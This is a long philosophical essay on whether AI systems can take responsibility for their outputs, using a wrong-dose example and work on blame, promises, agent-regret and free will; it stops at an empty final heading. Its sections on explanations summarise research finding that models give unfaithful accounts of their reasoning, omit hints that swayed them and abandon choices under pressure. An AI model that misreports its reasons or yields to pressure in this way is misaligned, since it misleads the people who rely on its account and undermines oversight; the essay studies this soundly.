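# Can AI systems take responsibility for what they produce?

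## The claim and the two reasons given for it

To take responsibility for something is to commit to answering for it, which means acknowledging what one did, explaining it and putting it right. As artificial intelligence (AI) systems have moved into medicine, law, business and research, many people have come to believe that a machine may do a job as well as a person, but that only a person can take responsibility for the result. If they are right, a person must answer for every diagnosis, contract and proof that a machine produces, however good the machines become. They usually give one of two reasons. One is that human beings have free will and can feel guilt or shame, so it makes sense to blame them. The other is that people have jobs, licences and reputations to lose, so they take care.

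A widely quoted version of the claim is decades older than today's AI systems. It holds that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". The line appears on a page that apparently comes from a 1979 IBM training course. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". The programmer Simon Willison looked for the original and found only a photograph of the page. According to Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, a Twitter user seems to have been the first to post the photograph, in February 2017, and said that the page came from internal training. A flood destroyed the paper original in 2019. IBM's corporate archives searched for the presentation several times without finding it, perhaps because branch offices often produced material that nobody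 archived. The page is probably genuine, but nothing shows that it was ever company policy.

Other text from the same handout shows faintly through the paper, and contributors to *IBM*, a thread on the forum Metabunk, reproduced a transcription. According to the text under the heading "The computer mandate", a computer has whatever authority its social environment grants it, a responsibility to perform as the programmer directed, and accountability of "none whatsoever". So the handout's writer thought a computer could have responsibility of a kind without accountability, a distinction that most later quotations omit. The "therefore" in the famous line needs a premise that the handout does not state, that only someone whom others can hold accountable may make a management decision. One contributor to the thread rejected the line on this point, arguing that whoever delegated authority to the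 machine is accountable for what it does. Masley instead argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that social punishment is only a means to better behaviour and that computers are easier to correct than people.

Recent versions of the claim focus on what one can do to a person but not to a program. Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, points out that nobody can fire an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as sending messages or changing files), and that it cannot explain itself to a regulator or absorb the cost of a mistake. In The Open University's *'Sue me, please'*, the law graduate Freddie Spindler imagines a robot builder that leaves a leaking roof and whose supplier, on the other side of the world, blames another firm's software update. A human builder has a name, an address and a contract, and Spindler suspects that being easier to sue may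 become the human's main selling point. In *Responsibility is the Human Moat*, the software tester James Bach (2026) recalls that he left school at 16 to program video games and could not sign a binding contract until California recognised him as an emancipated minor. He writes that no such legal status exists for an AI tool.

Professions have begun to write the claim into their rules and marketing. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, states that responsibility for the correctness of a published result "remains exclusively with the human authors" when they have used automated techniques. In *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable* (2026), Hron, chief technology officer of the information company Thomson Reuters, says that when an AI system acts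 for a lawyer, the lawyer is still accountable and the system is not.

Some people who claim that AI cannot take responsibility are really worried about bad advice. In *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership*, Yahnite (2026), a sales consultant, describes a meeting to which a chief executive brought a chatbot's recommendation of a sales platform. Yahnite recommended a cheaper and more suitable one. A better chatbot would fix the bad advice, but it would not settle who takes responsibility.

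### The same wrong dose

A hypothetical example separates the two questions. A doctor recommends 10 milligrams of a drug for a patient who should have 1. In another hospital, staff enter the notes of a near-identical patient into an AI system, which also recommends 10 milligrams. In each hospital, a nurse gives the recommended dose and the patient falls seriously ill. The advice was equally bad and did equal harm, so any difference in responsibility has to come from a difference between the doctor and the system.

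The system in the example is a large language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots. It produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over huge quantities of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Often they then train it by reward. The model produces whole answers, people or automatic procedures score them, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) describes only the first stage and states that training involves no sampling. This is wrong for training by reward, because the scored answers are sampled from the model itself.

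When someone uses the trained model, it computes a score *z* for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. The software then draws a token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If the next token is a dose in milligrams, the correct token "1" has a score of 5, the wrong token "10" has a score of 3, and all other tokens have negligible probability, then at a temperature of 1 the output is 1 milligram about 88% of the time and 10 milligrams about 12% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the output is wrong about 2% of the time. Developers can also have the software always take the top-scoring token. Models that write out intermediate reasoning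 before they answer generate that reasoning the same way.

The wrong dose can therefore arise in two ways. Training may have given "10" the highest score, in which case most runs will repeat the error. Or "1" has the highest score but the random draw picked "10", in which case a second try would probably give the right dose. Doctors make mistakes in roughly similar ways, through ignorance and through slips, so this alone does not settle who can take responsibility.

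### What "responsible" can mean

Trent's three complaints about AI agents are complaints about three different things. Firing is a penalty, explaining oneself to a regulator is a matter of giving reasons, and absorbing the cost is a matter of who pays. English uses "responsible" for all of these and for several others besides:

- Causal responsibility is having brought something about. In an example of Keshet's, a person who does harm during an epileptic seizure has caused it, though we would not normally blame them.
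- Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. A hospital pharmacist has to check prescriptions, including all the ones that turn out to be correct.
- Moral responsibility is being a fitting target of praise or blame for what one does. A doctor who guesses at a dose because looking it up is tedious deserves blame for the guess.
- Answerability is being open to a demand for the reasons for which one acted. The patient's family may ask the doctor why she chose 10 milligrams, and she owes them a reply even if it clears her.
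- Accountability is being subject to others' judgement and to consequences imposed by them. A medical regulator may review the doctor's conduct and suspend her licence.
- Liability is a legal duty to pay or be penalised for harm, and it can exist without moral fault. In June 2026, as Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries.

The AI system in the dosing case plainly has causal responsibility, because its recommendation led to the injection just as the doctor's did. It may also have something like a role, in the thin sense of the IBM handout, since the hospital set it a task. Liability, however, falls on a company or a person rather than the machine. Google argued that users could check the summaries themselves, but the court rejected this defence and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

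Answerability is harder to judge, because a language model will supply an explanation to anyone who types the question. What the family wants is the reasons *for which* the recommendation was made, and a fluent paragraph written afterwards may or may not contain them. The humans nearby may be no better placed. Shabad, writing for the business school IMD, holds that to answer for a decision one must have been its author, have weighed the trade-offs and have been able to choose differently. Staff who merely supervise an automated system can describe what it did, on this view, but cannot answer for it. (Where a machine does harm and no human is a fitting target of blame either, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.)

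In each of these senses, being responsible is different from being held responsible and from taking responsibility. A driver who knocks down a cyclist and escapes unseen is responsible, even though nobody holds him responsible. If a court convicts the wrong driver, it holds someone responsible who is not. A new head of department may take responsibility for a backlog of complaints that built up before she arrived. She did not cause it and is not to blame for it, but from now on she will answer for it and clear it. Being responsible is a fact about a person and what they did, while holding someone responsible is something other people do. Only taking responsibility is up to the person concerned. Bach and his co-authors, Jon Bach and Michael Bolton, also treat it as a choice in their principles for business, under which people can take, share, decline or delegate responsibility as long as there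 is a clear procedure for doing so.

### The blame argument and the motive argument

The reason that appeals to free will and guilt is about who is fit to be blamed. Call it the blame argument:

1. An agent can take responsibility for what it does only if it is the kind of agent that can be a fitting target of blame.
2. Only an agent that has free will and can feel guilt or shame is of that kind.
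3. AI systems have no free will and cannot feel guilt or shame.
4. Therefore AI systems cannot take responsibility for what they do.

Keshet defends a similar argument without the appeal to emotions. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and must be able to regard its actions as its own. In his view, having these capacities is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility. A person who sees a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, whereas a thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect, and he concludes that they are not fit subjects of moral responsibility. The further claim that they cannot *take* responsibility still requires premise 1.

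The reason that appeals to jobs and reputations is about who has a motive to be careful. Call it the motive argument. It turns on sanctions, meaning costs imposed on someone because of what they did, such as dismissal, a fine or the loss of a licence:

1. High-stakes work is in safe hands only if whoever does it has a motive to be careful.
2. That motive comes from the prospect of sanctions.
3. No sanction can cost an AI system anything.
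4. Therefore high-stakes work is not in safe hands when an AI system does it alone.

Deb Roy, a professor at MIT, gives the fullest defence of premise 3 in *Words Without Consequence*, an essay for The Atlantic (Roy, 2026). He writes that speakers ordinarily risk social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation. In a passage that MIT News quotes, he argues that all of these presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse" by what it says, and that a language model contains no such agent. *Uncopyable?*, a post on the blog of the academic publisher De Gruyter, similarly argues that AI cannot lose trust, reputation or sleep. Bach uses the economists' term "moral hazard", the tendency to act recklessly when someone else bears the consequences.

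Premises 1 and 2 are weaker. A pocket calculator has no motives, yet it is safer to rely on for long division than most people, which counts against premise 1. Conscientious doctors presumably check doses for reasons besides fear of the regulator, which counts against premise 2. Moral hazard explains why a person who *could* take care does not bother, but it much less clearly describes a machine whose care, or lack of it, comes from training.

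Either argument could be sound while the other fails. A guard dog that has learned to dread a scolding has a motive to behave, yet few people think it morally to blame for biting the postman. An AI system might likewise have no free will and feel no guilt, but still have something it acts to keep. The third premise of the motive argument would then be false, but the blame argument would be unaffected. Conversely, a doctor on the last day before her retirement may be fully insured and indifferent to what her colleagues think. No sanction would affect her, but if she guesses at a dose, she is as much to blame as a doctor at the start of a career. An AI system with free will and a capacity for guilt, but no job, money or licence, would be in the same position.

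Different evidence also bears on the two arguments. If a large trial found that AI systems made far fewer dosing errors than doctors, it would badly weaken the motive argument, since the reason for wanting a careful prescriber is to have fewer errors. It would not affect the blame argument. Bach and his co-authors use both arguments in one document, but they rely on blame when they hold that ethical business requires human oversight "even with highly reliable AI", because the central question is whose problem a failure is and who will put it right.

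Guilt plays a part in both arguments. In the blame argument, it is part of what makes someone a fitting target of blame. In the other, it motivates people to be careful because it hurts. A doctor who dreads guilt has a reason to check the dose again even on her last day at work, when no regulator will ever hear of the mistake.

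## What a person does in taking responsibility

Suppose the doctor who recommended 10 milligrams learns the next morning that her patient has overdosed and is in intensive care. She began taking responsibility the day before, when she signed the prescription and committed herself to answering for the dose. Now she has to accept the overdose as something she did, not just something that happened on her ward. She has to tell the family and the hospital truthfully why she chose that dose. She also has to do what she can to put things right, by helping to treat the patient and changing how she checks her prescriptions.

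People often do some of this without the rest. A company may settle a lawsuit and compensate the plaintiffs without admitting fault. A minister may announce that she takes full responsibility for a scandal and then refuse to explain how it happened. In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze divides taking responsibility into accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them, partly because obligations can exist without fault. For example, a parent may not be to blame for what a child did but still seem obliged to do something about it. Goetze doesn't list giving reasons separately, but it is worth adding for AI systems because it is the part that language models appear to do best.

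### Committing oneself beforehand

People mostly commit themselves by speaking or signing. Philosophers call promises, statements and orders "speech acts" because the speaker does something by uttering them. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr points out that speech acts create obligations to particular people. If a friend tells you that the bank opens on Sundays, she owes it to you to be right, or at least to have a good reason for saying so. If you find the bank shut, you can complain to her, but a passing stranger normally cannot. A careless driver who injures someone, by contrast, answers to the whole community.

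A chatbot's output has the same form as these commitments. In one of Löhr's examples, a user complains that a film did not start when the chatbot said it would, and the chatbot replies, "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future." It is unclear who now owes the user anything. Most of the philosophers Löhr discusses think the machine is only a proxy through which a person or company speaks. Nickel calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system to a promise, and Green and Michel attribute the speech to the engineers who designed the system.

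Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you the apology. But he thinks the view fails for an assistant that keeps learning from its owner. He imagines an "Alexa 2.0" with a warning in its manual that it may need a year to adapt. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians inspect the device and find no defect, since making mistakes is part of how it learns. Löhr concludes that nobody at Amazon broke a promise, because nobody there controlled or could have predicted this particular failure.

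This leads Löhr to a dilemma. If the chatbot itself made the promise, it must be able to owe something to someone, and we have to widen our notion of responsibility to include it. If it cannot owe anything, it never really promised or asserted anything, and we have no words for what it does when it produces such sentences. Löhr prefers to widen the notion.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Employers are routinely bound by clerks' promises that no manager foresaw, so a person or company can count as the speaker without controlling the exact words. The German court that treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own expression reasoned similarly. Unlike with Alexa 2.0, the developers of most current chatbots fix the model's internal numbers before release, and talking to a user does not change them, so the excuse that the device is still learning from its owner does not apply.

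People could still describe what chatbots say even if chatbots made no promises. They say that a clock tells the time and that a ticket machine asks for payment without supposing that either machine owes them anything. Löhr concedes in a note that a promise *normally* creates obligations but that an utterance might count as a promise without creating any. If so, a chatbot could make promises in a thin sense that binds nobody. A user who relied on such a promise would still have a complaint, but against whoever offered the service.

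A commitment also has to last until the time comes to keep it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a test of whether a language model can hold on to a decision. The researchers set up a game in which the model supposedly had a secret choice. When the text the model was processing contained no choice, its internal state held no particular choice to recall later. When the researchers added the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the model gave that choice a probability of about 99.9%. In a separate check, the two models tested recovered the established choice in all 160 cases. The models could therefore keep to a choice very reliably, but only if it was in the text.

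The promise about film times works the same way. If no software saves the promise, it has no effect on the next conversation. If the product saves it and includes it in the model's input each time, the model may keep it more faithfully than a forgetful person would. Keeping a commitment is therefore partly a solvable engineering problem.

Being bound by a commitment is harder to engineer. Butlin and Viebahn, whom Löhr quotes, suggest that anyone who asserts something puts their credibility at risk, and like Roy they doubt that a chatbot has anything to lose. People also benefit from accepting this risk, because someone who declines to answer for what she does will not be trusted to do much. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* gives the example of a driver who pleads incompetence to escape a speeding ticket, and who may avoid the fine but lose the licence. A doctor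 who signs a prescription accepts the risk of blame in return for the authority to prescribe, whereas a chatbot that outputs "I promise" makes no such exchange.

### Owning what one did

In the best-known example of owning an act, the person is not to blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in his essay "Moral Luck" (reproduced on the website Information Philosopher), describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret. The driver can regret having killed the child, whereas a spectator can regret only that she died. Friends will rightly try to console him by saying it was not his fault, but they would begin to have doubts about him if he agreed too quickly. He may also try to make amends, even symbolically, which Williams treats as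 an expression of the regret.

In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2001) changes the example so that the driver is slightly at fault. She imagines two drivers who have both neglected to have their brakes checked, raising the risk of an accident by the same ten per cent. A child runs in front of one of them and dies, while the other gets home safely. Wolf thinks the drivers deserve equal blame, because they were equally careless and the rest was luck. But suppose the driver who killed the child reasons that thousands of people neglect their brakes and that he is no worse than they are. He is right, but Wolf still finds his response appalling, because he treats the death as having little to do with him.

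Wolf suggests that he lacks a virtue that has no name. People who have it expect to be held accountable for what they do, and they take a generous view of what that includes when someone has to bear a loss. For example, they offer to pay for a vase they broke even if it is unclear whether they were careless. People might admire the same offer from a bystander, but they would also find it puzzling. Wolf adds that people can overdo this, and that the virtue consists in offering the right amount to the right person. She considers it a virtue because it resembles generosity and because it reflects the fact that people affect one another by accident as well as on purpose.

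These examples bear on the first premise of the blame argument, that only the kind of agent that can be blamed can take responsibility. Williams's driver takes responsibility for a death that nobody should blame him for, so a person can take responsibility for an act without being to blame for it. This doesn't refute the premise, because others could still fittingly blame the driver for other things. But its defenders have to explain why taking responsibility for a blameless act should require being the kind of agent that can be blamed.

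David Enoch offers one possible explanation in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011). He thinks people are responsible for their own actions whether or not they accept it, while some events are too remote to take responsibility for. A person alive today cannot become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves by announcing that he takes responsibility for it. Enoch uses the term "penumbral agency" for the cases in between, which may include the actions of one's young children or one's country and the unforeseen results of one's own conduct. A person is not initially responsible for these things but can become responsible by an act of will, and sometimes has a moral duty to do so. On Enoch's view, the lorry driver is not responsible for the child's death but would do wrong if he refused to take responsibility for it.

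Elinor Mason (2023) thinks taking responsibility is less of a leap than this. In *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, she follows the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen in picturing the self as a dense core that thins out towards the edges. Controlled actions belong to the core. Slips, emotions and unforeseen results lie further out, and whether a person should own them depends on who she is. In one example, a man has done all he can for his depressed child and his equally depressed brother, and he feels love and sadness but no responsibility for either. Mason thinks he is getting parenthood slightly wrong, because a parent should feel something like responsibility for a child's unhappiness even when there is nothing left to do. People can also own too much. Mothers often feel guilty for failing to meet impossible demands, and an expatriate football fan in another of Mason's examples grieves for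 days over England's defeat.

Mason also suspects that Enoch has described only the acceptance of liability. Someone can agree to pay for damage, as an insurer does, without regarding the act that caused it as her own. If Mason is right, a machine that could pay would still not have taken responsibility in the sense that matters to Williams and Wolf.

Enoch and Mason disagree about whether taking responsibility creates something new, but both think it extends from something the agent already has. For Enoch, this is a core of actions the agent is responsible for anyway, surrounded by a penumbra of things she can take responsibility for. For Mason, it is a self, and the agent takes responsibility at its edges. If an AI system has neither a core nor a self, it has nothing to extend from. A hospital director could more easily take responsibility for the system's errors as part of her own penumbra.

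An AI system has no obvious centre. When a chatbot outputs "I recommended 10 milligrams", the word "I" could refer to the conversation, the model or the product. The conversation is continuous, but it may have ended before the patient fell ill. The model, the file of numbers that training produced, lasts longer, but it runs in thousands of conversations at once, and nothing from one reaches another unless software carries it over. The product lasts longest, but its owner may put a different model behind the same name next month. With the doctor, there is no such choice, because the woman who hears about the overdose is the one who signed the prescription, and she remembers signing it.

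Experiments suggest that models treat an answer differently depending on whether the prompt presents it as their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to its earlier answer when that answer was visible. When the prompt instead attributed the answer to a different model of similar size, the model changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that was not significant.

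*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested more directly whether models accept a choice falsely attributed to them. Fifteen models each chose the better of two responses, and the experimenter then thanked them for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six did so in between 4.1% and 33.0%. In a second version, the models' first reply contained only their choice and no reasoning. Four models became significantly more likely to accept the false attribution, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still rejected nearly every one. Wu concludes that some models were matching text and others were re-reading the original responses. Both methods rely on the transcript, as a doctor might rely on her notes.

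The models did much worse under pressure. When the experimenter correctly stated what a model had chosen but pushed it to change its choice, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. Someone who disowns a decision as soon as a colleague objects has not taken much responsibility for it. The models in Wu's experiment are all older than the best current ones, which may give way less often.

### Giving a true account

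Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence*, stresses that people always answer *to* someone, as a doctor does to a patient's family. He takes the idea from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who is thinking of a defendant answering a charge in court. Duff holds that the defendant must be able to engage with reasons. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it gives the reasons that actually led to the act.

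In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test on three reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. When a hint changed their answer, these models described it much more reliably than ordinary models did.

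However, what a model writes while reasoning may not reach the person who asked. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The paper also cites an Anthropic study in which the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 was faithful as little as 25% of the time for some types of hint.

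Some researchers think the hint test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint and that keyword searches can mislead. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option D and find a good argument for it, which the explanation would then report correctly. But this defence does not help much when someone has to answer for a decision. If a doctor chose a drug after a salesman's visit and told the family only about its pharmacology, every word might be true and they would still feel misled. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work that draws a similar distinction, in which models that appear faithful are hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

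A different kind of test supplies what the model said was missing and checks whether its choice changes. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave models a question and several candidate answers, each with a short profile. After choosing, the model had to say what was missing from the profile of a candidate it had rejected. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was asked which film's director died later. It rejected a 1921 film and said that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence stating that the director had died in 2010 and asked again, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length had no effect, so the stated reason did seem to matter in this case.

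Over many questions, the results were mixed. Rastogi tested three small models choosing between four candidates. On questions where only one of the two insertions made the model switch to the rejected candidate, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But the difference was not significant with three other models. The clearest finding was that even an irrelevant sentence was more likely to make a model switch to a candidate it had just criticised than to one it had not mentioned. About 32% of the models' specific complaints were also false, because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact.

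The most favourable evidence comes from testing whether a model's explanations help predict what it will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other AI models predicted a model's answer to an altered version of a question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The best models' explanations helped correct about a third of the wrong predictions, so they contain information about how those models decide. But most of the errors remained, and a few explanations were badly misleading. In one driving dilemma, a model's explanation implied a choice that it did not make when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

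Larger models do better on some of these tests. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own verdict on it, and the larger models more often found an edit that worked. But *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models trained on example explanations struggled to state the factors they had correctly identified as influential. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found after-the-fact rationalisation in response to naturally worded questions, so the failures do not depend on planted hints.

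But people also invent reasons. In an experiment that Wu describes, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. They talked about supposed differences in the stockings instead. Petter Johansson and colleagues later asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed one, they went on to justify a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

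Wu repeated the trick with 50 people who were comparing pairs of AI-written answers. The page that asked them to justify their choice showed each person the answer they had rejected four times. The participants caught 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them caught none. One participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown a garbled answer in which Lucifer *is* a planet, the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate". These results suggest that many of the models in Wu's study noticed a false attribution more reliably than people did, but the comparison favors the models because they still had access to their first reply and the people did not.

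A tendency to make up reasons cannot by itself disqualify AI systems from taking responsibility, because it would disqualify everyone. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) goes too far when it describes a model as producing probable text with no access to the causes it claims to describe, since the explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* improved predictions. People probably also explain themselves better when more is at stake. They notice a third to a half of the swaps when an experimenter reverses their stated moral or political opinions, and a doctor who looked up a dose in a table can usually remember doing so.

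A model's decision is in one respect easier to explain accurately than a person's. The hospital can run the same model on the same notes repeatedly, changing details such as the patient's weight, to learn which ones affect the dose. It can't rerun the doctor's decision to see what she would have prescribed for a lighter patient. The family might therefore get a more accurate explanation than any doctor could give them, but it would come from investigators examining the model as they would an aircraft part after a crash.

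### Making repair

A doctor who understands why she made a mistake can do something about it, but a model's insight into its own mistake may not change what it does next. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked which writer had produced which answer. The teenager's answer was the most formal. DeepSeek V4 matched 23% of the answers correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, while its average stated confidence was 88%. After learning the true ages, it often diagnosed the error well, and in 68 of its 114 explanations it named its own stereotyping. Each session was independent, so these diagnoses could not improve later attempts, whereas a person who kept giving the same diagnosis and carried on regardless would look insincere.

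Whether an AI system can put something right therefore depends on what people have connected it to. An AI agent that has deleted the wrong file may be able to restore it from a backup and write to everyone affected. In the hospital, a system with access to patient records could search for other patients on the same drug and warn their wards within seconds, which the doctor could not do. The chatbot in the dosing example has no such access. No later conversation will contain the news that the patient fell ill unless someone comes back and tells it. If the developers hear of the error, they may be able to correct it for every hospital at once. This is Masley's point that computers are easier to correct than people, though the developers make the correction, not the chatbot.

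Compensation is different because someone has to give up money or effort. Wolf compares her nameless virtue to generosity because the person who pays for the vase gives up something of her own. An AI agent with permission to issue refunds gives up nothing, since the money belongs to the company. A chatbot also gives up nothing when it apologises, which it does readily. The customer who gets a refund has no reason to mind. But Williams observes that people can pay compensation without agent-regret, merely because it would be unfair for the victim to bear the cost. An AI agent's refund is at most compensation of this kind.

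### Giving reasons without being responsible

The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues that before language models existed, anything that could speak and give reasons could also be held responsible. People therefore tested for responsibility by asking for reasons, and didn't notice that the two abilities might be separate. Language models can give reasons, but nobody has checked whether they can be held responsible, and asking them for reasons doesn't test this because reason-giving is exactly what they reproduce. AI researchers also write that a model "wants" or "knows" something. Such descriptions may predict behaviour well, but the predictions would be the same whether or not the model was someone who could want things.

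This argument oversimplifies the history. Long before 2022, people distinguished the ability to explain an action from the ability to take responsibility for it. An eight-year-old can give reasons for hitting his sister, but adults do not hold him fully responsible. A press officer can explain a decision she had no part in. The argument is right, though, that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of responsibility when it comes from a system trained to produce fluent text.

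One commenter on the post argues that the matter is already settled, because a language model cannot make amends, pay penalties or be compelled to do anything, its testimony is unreliable, and it has no continuing existence as a coherent thing. The commenter compares it to a person who is wholly unfit to take part in legal proceedings. But developers can retrain a model or switch it off, which is more compulsion than any court has over a witness, and its testimony is unreliable but not worthless, judging by the experiments with explanations. The lack of a continuing existence is the most serious objection, because promises, ownership and amends all need someone who is still there afterwards. The post's author then asked why researchers go on using words that imply the opposite. The answer was that the words are a useful metaphor, just as people talk about the legs of a table without expecting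 it to walk.

The blogger timfduffy, in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, takes the other side. Some models reason badly about morality because of poor training or manipulation by a user, but some people also reason badly because of their genes or upbringing, and other people take this into account when deciding how accountable to hold them. He thinks people could do the same for models, and that treating models as moral agents should lead them to behave better. If he is right about the effect, people have a good reason to *hold* models responsible. But that would not show that the models take responsibility, just as the guard dog's dread of a scolding does not show that the dog takes responsibility.

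Current AI systems do some of the repair where people have given them the tools, and they give explanations that are partly true, as people do. They can also stick to a decision that is written down in front of them. When they output a promise or the words "my mistake", they are imitating what a person does, because the words bind no one and the system gives nothing up. They lack an owner of the act that outlasts the conversation and has something of its own to make amends with. Engineers could give a system a longer memory, and a legislature could perhaps let it hold a bank account. Neither change would make the wrong dose the system's own doing in the way it was the doctor's, unless the system also controlled its choice of dose in the right way.

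## Whether AI systems lack the free will that responsibility needs

People blame the doctor for guessing the dose largely because she could have looked it up. They would not blame her if she had written the prescription while sleepwalking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives examples of excuses, such as "I had no choice" and "I couldn't help it". When these excuses are true, they seem to work because the person lacked control over what happened. Philosophers call this control free will. According to the blame argument, AI systems never have it, so "I couldn't help it" would always be true of them.

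The usual reason for thinking that AI systems lack free will is that a computer only does what its program and inputs make it do. Philosophers had the same worry about people long before there were computers. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, a course handout, sets out the classic argument from determinism. If determinism is true, earlier causes necessitate every human action, so nobody could ever have acted otherwise. But free will requires that one could have acted otherwise, so nobody has free will. Hard determinists accept this conclusion. Libertarians (in the non-political sense) agree that determinism would rule out free will, but they think determinism is false. Compatibilists think that people can have free will even if determinism is true. In a survey of professional philosophers published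 in 2023, almost 60% called themselves compatibilists.

Determinism is not the only obstacle to free will in a language model. If it were, developers could remove it by letting the software draw tokens at random instead of always taking the top-scoring one. But nobody thinks that a hospital could make its AI system responsible by increasing this randomness, which would mainly produce more wrong doses. The philosopher John Martin Fischer makes a similar point about people in *Precis of My Way* (2010). He thinks it would be odd if our status as responsible agents depended on whether physicists found that the laws of nature hold with a probability of 100% or only 99%.

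### Being able to do otherwise

The classic argument assumes that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false.

In Frankfurt's first example, Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and obeys, the threat excuses him. But suppose he acts on his original decision, although the threat would have been enough to make him do the same thing. Frankfurt thinks Jones is then just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. One could object that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example to remove that option. A man called Black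 wants Jones to do a certain thing and can tell from a twitch in Jones's face what he is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide on anything else, Black would manipulate his brain to change the decision. But Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet it seems unreasonable to excuse him, because everything happened just as it would have without Black.

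Frankfurt proposed a different principle, that a person is not responsible if he did something *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

Some philosophers reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have shown the other sign and triggered Black's intervention. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to explain why Jones is responsible. It is hard to see how the possibility of a different twitch could make anyone blameworthy. Another compatibilist, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, thinks that Frankfurt's argument is bad and that his stories should not change the minds of people who start from the commonsense principle.

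To adapt Frankfurt's case to the hospital, suppose that the ordering software has a fault that would turn any recommended dose of this drug into 10 milligrams. The AI system recommends 10 milligrams, so the fault changes nothing. The patient would have got 10 milligrams whatever the system did, but this does not explain why the system recommended that dose. If Frankfurt is right, the fault would excuse neither a doctor who used the same software nor the AI system. Any excuse the system has must lie in how it arrived at the dose.

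### Responding to reasons

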